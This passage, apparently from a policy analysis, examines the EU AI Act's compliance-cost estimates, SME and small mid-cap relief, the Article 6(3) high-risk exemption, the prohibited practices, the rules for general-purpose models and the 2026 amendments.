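In 2022 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted Parliament's own staff to redo the impact assessment. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, he challenged the 10% share, the €32 wage and the absence of legal fees, and asked why nobody had counted the loss when small firms avoid AI altogether. The supporting study backs up several of these points. It left out legal advice because fees vary so much, and some firms interviewed for it said they might avoid regulated systems.

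Voss's alternative figure for the high-risk share was weaker. He warned that up to 35% of the European economy could be affected, which matches Mueller's count of "high-risk" sectors, but CEPS had pointed out that the proposal covered only particular uses within those sectors.

Better evidence came from *AI Act* (2023) by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry. It classified 106 actual systems for common business functions under the draft rules and found that 18% were high-risk, 42% were low-risk and 40% were unclear, with one system possibly prohibited. The high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%, although appliedAI reported that the EU institutions expected most of the unclear cases to be low-risk. The sample included similar numbers of systems from each business function, regardless of how common those systems were in practice. Human resources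 accounted for ten of the 106 systems but nine of the 19 high-risk ones. Excluding human resources, the high-risk share is about 10%.

*Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a larger study published by the appliedAI Institute for Europe in 2026, covers 628 German AI startups with 2,451 use cases. A language model classified the use cases from public descriptions, and legal experts then reviewed them. Of the 559 startups they could classify, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The institute concluded that the Commission's estimate does not apply to German AI startups.

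That comparison is not direct, because the Commission estimated a share of systems, while the institute counted firms by their riskiest product. The startups had about four use cases each. If each use case had a 7% chance of being high-risk, independently of the others, about a quarter of the firms would have at least one high-risk use case. A firm's products tend to resemble one another, so the share of use cases that are high-risk is probably above 7%, but it could still be within the Commission's range. The study does show that many young AI firms would have to comply. The Commission's statement that the "vast majority" of SMEs would not be affected is true of SMEs in general but less reassuring for those that make AI.

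The next table shows how the total for 2025 changes with the high-risk share. It leaves out verification and quality management systems.

| High-risk share | At the Commission's cost per system | At the supporting study's cost per system |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €150 million | €360 million |
| 15% | €450 million | €1,090 million |
| 18% | €540 million | €1,310 million |
| 25% | €750 million | €1,820 million |
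| 58% | €1,740 million | €4,210 million |

If 25% of AI systems are high-risk, compliance costs come to between 1% and 3% of the €65 billion that the Commission expected Europe to invest in AI. The Commission may well have underestimated the total cost, but even a higher figure looks bearable for the economy as a whole. A firm with one high-risk product, however, pays the same regardless of how many other high-risk products there are.

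### What a small firm would pay

According to the European Commission, the average SME produces €174,000 of value added a year. Value added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, and has to cover wages as well as profit. The average is €69,000 for micro-enterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, and €71.6 million for large companies. A compliance cost of €7,000 is therefore 4% of a year's value added for the average SME, 10% for the average micro-enterprise and 0.01% for the average large company.

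The comparison becomes much worse when a quality management system is included. Under the supporting study's formula, a firm with five employees and no existing system would pay about €172,000–244,000 in the first year. Removing the outside audits and reviews, which most Annex III providers would not need, still leaves about €127,000–180,000. Half or nearly half of the low figure is the salary of a full-time compliance officer, whom a firm of five is unlikely to hire. The average micro-enterprise is also a poor model for an AI startup with outside investors. Still, the cost could be a large part of a small firm's budget, which the €6,000–7,000 figure does not reflect.

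The Commission admitted that SMEs would in principle suffer more than large companies, but it refused to exempt them. Software is easy to copy, so a small firm's product can affect millions of people. If a company with eight employees sells a credit-scoring model to a large bank, the developer's size makes no difference to a rejected borrower. An exemption could also have damaged trust in small suppliers, which, unlike famous companies, have no reputation to rely on. This is a convincing argument against an exemption based on staff numbers, but it applies less to a small firm whose product reaches few people. The Commission did not examine an exemption based on both the firm's size and the system's reach.

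### Relief in place of an exemption

The 2021 proposal gave small providers priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision. They would also get advice and pay lower fees for outside conformity assessments. The Commission could not put a value on this support. It concluded that the requirements "would not create a barrier to market entry for SMEs", but also conceded that the support would not fully offset the costs and that some SMEs might stay out of certain markets. Free advice helps mainly with understanding the rules, which the Commission itself described as a small part of the cost. The lower fees do not help the many providers that assess themselves.

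Parliament and the Council added more in the 2024 Act:

| Measure | Who qualifies | Effect on costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation (Article 11) | SMEs | Lowers the fixed cost of each system |
| Simplified elements of the quality management system (Article 63) | Micro-enterprises without partner or linked companies | Lowers the fixed cost of entering the market |
| Reduced assessment fees (Article 62) | SMEs | Lowers a fixed cost, but only if an outside body assesses the system |
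| Priority access to sandboxes, normally free of charge (Articles 57, 58 and 62) | SMEs | Saves on advice and testing; the requirements still apply |
| Training and a channel for questions (Article 62) | SMEs | Saves on advice |
| Lower maximum fines (Article 99(6)) | SMEs | Does not lower compliance costs; limits the loss after a breach |

Article 63 eases the most expensive duty, the quality management system, but in 2024 it helped only the smallest firms. A company with 30 employees had to rely on Article 17's general rule that the system should be proportionate to the organisation's size. Simplified documentation is open to all SMEs but saves less. If it halved the documentation cost estimated by the Commission, a firm would save about €2,200 per system.

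The sandboxes mostly help firms bear the costs. A firm that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith cannot be fined under the Act, and it can use the authority's report as evidence in its conformity assessment. The Commission also cited research on a sandbox for financial firms, which found that companies that entered raised 15% more capital on average over the next two years. Authorities may have picked firms that were already promising, so the sandbox may not have caused all of the increase.

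For most breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two amounts and SMEs the lower. An SME with a turnover of €2 million would thus risk at most €60,000 rather than €15 million.

The appliedAI Institute for Europe's startup study found no difference in private funding between startups in different risk tiers, an early indication of how investors see these burdens. However, the high-risk duties did not yet apply, and the institute warned that the finding was purely descriptive. It also said it was unclear how much money the relief would save.

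### The extension to small mid-caps

All of this relief stopped at the SME threshold, so a firm could lose it by hiring its 250th employee. In a position paper, the German AI Association (KIBV, 2026) complained that the Act's support for innovation left out a critical group of companies just above the limit. These small mid-caps have outgrown SME status but employ fewer than 750 people and stay below set financial limits.

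The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, offered small mid-caps simplified documentation, quality management requirements scaled to their size and special consideration when authorities set penalties. The Commission also planned guidelines on which parts of a quality management system SMEs and small mid-caps could simplify, which would extend that relief well beyond micro-enterprises. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that small mid-caps now also have priority access to sandboxes, but that the underlying obligations, such as risk management and conformity assessment, have not changed.

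The argument for the extension is that firms should not face a sudden rise in costs as they grow. But firms that outgrow the new cutoff would still face one, and a firm with 600 employees can absorb the cost of a compliance officer much more easily than a firm with six. Small firms may also have to share places in the sandboxes with larger ones. The simplified quality management rules would help small firms more, since they reduce the cost that those firms find hardest to bear.

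The Commission expected the whole 2025 package to save €297–433 million, but did not prepare an impact assessment. It described the changes as technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, called the savings estimates overly simplistic and one-sided, and argued that negative effects could outweigh the savings. In 2021 the Commission had estimated the costs in money terms, but not the benefits of protection. In 2025 it again gave no monetary estimate for any protection that people might lose.

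## The disputes over what each tier should cover

Which systems fall into which tier determines how much the Act costs and whom it protects. The Council adopted its position, known as a general approach, in December 2022, and Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. The two then negotiated the final wording with the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues, and in December 2023 they reached the deal that became the 2024 Act. Governments mainly wanted to exempt harmless software and keep tools for their police. Parliament also wanted to exempt harmless software, but under closer supervision, and wanted a much longer list of bans.

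### The exemption from Annex III

In the 2021 proposal, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk, however small its role. BusinessEurope, a federation of employers' organisations, argued that the list could be interpreted too broadly, overlapped with product safety law and had "no clear methodology for defining a high-risk system". The concern about breadth was fair, because a program that files job applications by department is intended for recruitment just as much as one that rejects applicants.

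The Council of the European Union's solution, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), was to exempt a listed system from high-risk status if its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant decision or action. The Commission would have specified later, in an implementing act, when an output was purely accessory. BusinessEurope disliked that too, because firms would have had to wait for the act.

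The Council also removed deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and the verification of travel documents from Annex III, and added critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance. It let the Commission delete uses from the annex as well as add them. The 2024 Act keeps this power but allows a deletion only if the use no longer poses a significant risk and deleting it does not lower the overall level of protection.

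Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk" of harm, judged by the severity, intensity, probability and duration of the harm and by whom it could affect. A provider that thought its system fell below this level would have had to notify the authorities and give reasons, and the authorities would have had three months to object. This was closer to a real risk assessment than the other approach, but providers would have had to estimate probabilities for which the Commission had found little data.

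The negotiators combined the two ideas. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. A provider shows this by meeting one of four conditions. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
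- improve the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished text;
- detect patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, such as unusual marks from one teacher, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by indexing the files that an official will read.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of these conditions. Profiling, a term from the General Data Protection Regulation, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. The provider of an exempt system must document why it considers the system exempt before selling it, and must register the system in the EU database. The high-risk duties then do not apply to the provider or the deployers.

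### Two recruitment tools

Suppose one company sells a tool that copies details from CVs with different layouts into a standard form. Another sells a tool that scores the same CVs and lists the applicants from best to worst. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) lead to different results for the two:

| Question | Tool that reformats CVs | Tool that ranks applicants |
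|---|---|---|
| Is it intended for a listed use? | Yes, recruitment | Yes, recruitment |
| Does it meet one of the conditions? | Yes, a narrow procedural task | No, because it judges the applicants |
| Does it profile people? | No | Yes, it evaluates their suitability |
| Result | Exempt, but the provider must document and register it | High-risk, with all the duties |

The CV formatter would lose its exemption if it marked some CVs as more useful than others or hid any of them. The CV ranker would stay high-risk even if a recruiter made every final decision, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Its provider also couldn't split it into small modules and exempt each one, because the European Commission would classify the combined system.

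A CV-ranking tool would have had a better chance of avoiding the high-risk tier under the earlier texts. Under the Council's test, the provider could have argued that the ranking was purely accessory if recruiters read every CV anyway. Under Parliament's test, it could have argued that thorough bias testing made serious harm unlikely. The final rule is easier to apply, but it does not exempt a low-risk ranking tool, such as one that a bakery uses for ten applicants a year.

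The conditions could also exempt a harmful system. If the formatter doesn't recognise foreign degrees and leaves the field blank, qualified applicants could miss out on an interview. An authority might decide that the blanks materially influence the outcome and refuse the exemption. But according to the European Commission, risk is not assessed separately from the conditions, and a system that meets one may be exempt even though "certain risks might remain". The conditions describe the task a system performs, which is only a rough guide to the harm it can do.

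### Letting providers decide

The provider makes this assessment itself. In September 2023, 118 organisations joined AlgorithmWatch in calling on lawmakers to remove the exemption, which they blamed on lobbying by large technology companies (*EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act*, 2023). They were concerned that a company with an interest in avoiding the duties would decide whether they applied to it.

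Parliament's legal service also criticised the exemption, but Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reported that the leading members of Parliament largely kept it. The criticism is sometimes described as a legal opinion, but Parliament said its lawyers had issued only an informal paper, dated 13 October 2023, in correspondence published as AsktheEU's *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*. The paper was therefore a warning during the negotiations and did not formally find the exemption unlawful.

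The final text partly addresses the objection. The profiling rule keeps most software that judges individuals in the high-risk tier. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the duties. The law firm McCann FitzGerald concludes in *Employment Spotlight* that the exemption "offers limited relief" for employment tools. Calling it a "loophole" therefore seems too strong, at least for those tools.

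Public scrutiny has weakened, however. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. Parliament and the Council kept it in their 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, but dropped the provider's short summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption. A journalist can still look up which condition a provider says its hiring tool meets, but not why. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

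The guidelines could also change, because the May 2026 text is a draft. The European Commission accepted comments until 23 July and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* by the software vendor Secure Privacy. The Commission also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

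Parliament had more success with the fundamental rights impact assessment, which the Commission had rejected as unnecessary in 2021. Parliament wanted nearly every deployer of a high-risk system to carry one out. Article 27 of the final Act requires it only of public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and banks and insurers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and how people will oversee it. An ordinary private employer that buys the CV ranker does not have to do this, even though its rejected applicants are no better off than a ministry's.

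### The bans and their exceptions

Two early critiques of the 2021 proposal argued that it banned too little. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, pointed out that the ban on manipulation required physical or psychological harm, although such harm often builds up gradually and is hard to prove. They also noted that the ban on live face recognition covered its use by police but not its sale, so European firms could still supply it to repressive governments. Smuha and colleagues (2021), in *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI*, wanted lawmakers to extend the biometric ban beyond the police, consider banning private social scoring as well, and keep the list of bans open to revision.

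The Council accepted some of this. It extended the social scoring ban to private companies, and it protected people whose social or economic situation makes them vulnerable to manipulation. The final Act also covers manipulation that causes significant financial harm. Parliament went much further, above all on biometrics:

| Practice | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
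| Live biometric identification in public places | Banned for police, with exceptions | Banned for everyone | Banned for police, with exceptions |
| Biometric searches of recorded footage | High-risk | Banned, unless a court authorises a search over a serious crime | High-risk; police need authorisation to search for a suspect |
| Emotion recognition | High-risk for police and border control | Banned for police, border control, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons; high-risk elsewhere |
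| Predicting who will commit a crime | High-risk | Banned | Banned if based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV | No ban | Banned | Banned |

The governments kept live face recognition for police. The exceptions to the ban are largely those of the 2021 proposal, but they now cover missing persons generally, and a suspect's alleged crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years instead of three. Police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and, except in urgent cases, register the system before using it. The Council secured an explicit exclusion for national security, defence and military purposes, so the Act does not apply to a security agency that scans faces for these purposes.

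A complete ban on live facial recognition in public would stop police from using it to find an abducted child, and governments could reasonably refuse to accept that. But although the exceptions restrict whom the police may look for, the cameras still have to scan everyone who walks past. Parliament's ban would have prevented that intrusion, so the dispute over proportionality under the Charter was about whether rare but very serious cases could justify it.

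Smuha and colleagues also criticised the limits on future additions to Annex III. The Commission could add uses only within the eight existing areas, and the final Act keeps this restriction. Personalised pricing in online shops, for example, is in none of these areas, so adding it would take a new law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that, because the Act harmonises the rules for AI across the EU, it could prevent member states from regulating systems on which it imposes no duties. Recital 1 of the Council's text supports their concern because it rules out national restrictions on AI unless the law explicitly authorises them. The 2024 Act does allow national laws that protect workers better. In other fields, leaving a harmful use out of Annex III could mean that neither the EU nor a member state regulates it as AI.

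### Models without an intended use

The tiers depend on what a provider intends its system to do. Madiega (2023), in *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing for Parliament, describes the original framework as focused on "the specific utilisation of AI systems and associated risks". A large language model has no specific use, since one customer may have it write birthday poems while another has it screen job applicants. Treating every such model as high-risk would also burden customers who only want poems, but regulating only the hiring tool would make its maker responsible for training data it had never seen.

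The Council wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but left the details to a later implementing act and a further impact assessment. It adopted this position six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament then proposed direct duties for developers of general-purpose models, regardless of how customers used the models. BusinessEurope had already objected that broad regulation of general-purpose AI "defies the logic of the risk-based approach". In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy pressed for codes of conduct instead.

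The December 2023 deal put general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter. All providers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

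The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. The provider could still argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk, or change the threshold.

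Marcelin (2026), in *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, summarises the result as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. BusinessEurope was therefore right that this departs from the original logic, but that logic could not deal well with risks that come from the model itself. Developers can estimate computing power before training, which is an advantage, but it is a poor measure of harm. Better training methods can also make a smaller model as capable as an older one above the threshold.

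Products built on these models can still be high-risk. If a provider advertises a chatbot for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising shows the chatbot shortlisting candidates. A customer can also become a provider. If an employer sets up a chatbot to rank applicants when its provider has consistently excluded recruitment, the employer may take on the provider's duties.

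### The changes of 2026

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council explained that standards and national authorities were not ready, which would have made compliance much more expensive. Marcelin reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. So the Commission's 2021 prediction that standards would keep costs down had not yet come true.

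The delay also has a lasting effect, because a system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. According to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union, selling one unit before the duties apply also exempts later units of the same model. A company could therefore launch a CV ranker for private employers in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged without meeting the requirements.

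On 2 December 2026, the prohibited tier expanded to cover "nudification" apps, which make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose and those that foreseeably produce such material because the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. A general image generator can therefore fall under it. Lawmakers explained why this ban is proportionate, which the Commission's 2021 memorandum had not done for the original bans. The new ban excludes consensual and unrealistic images and requires only reasonable safeguards from providers that do not intend the misuse.

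The amendment also moved machinery out of the directly applicable high-risk rules. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) argue that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and doesn't brake, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI itself was at fault. They also argue that the Act already had ways to avoid duplicate paperwork.

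The move itself need not delay protection, because the high-risk duties for other products start on the same day. The year's delay comes from the general postponement. Ståhl and Romani make a stronger argument when they warn that the new requirements could be late or weaker than the old ones. They also worry that lawmakers could narrow the term "safety component" further, which could exclude AI-supported braking. The 2026 definition still includes it, since emergency braking is meant to prevent injury.

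Raposo takes the opposite view in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), arguing that the Act still over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". This is largely true of Annex III, since the amendment removed none of its uses and left the main requirements in place. But it understates the change for machinery makers and for small firms, which could save a significant amount of money under the simpler quality management rules. How much protection factory workers keep depends on the requirements that the Commission adds to the Machinery Regulation.
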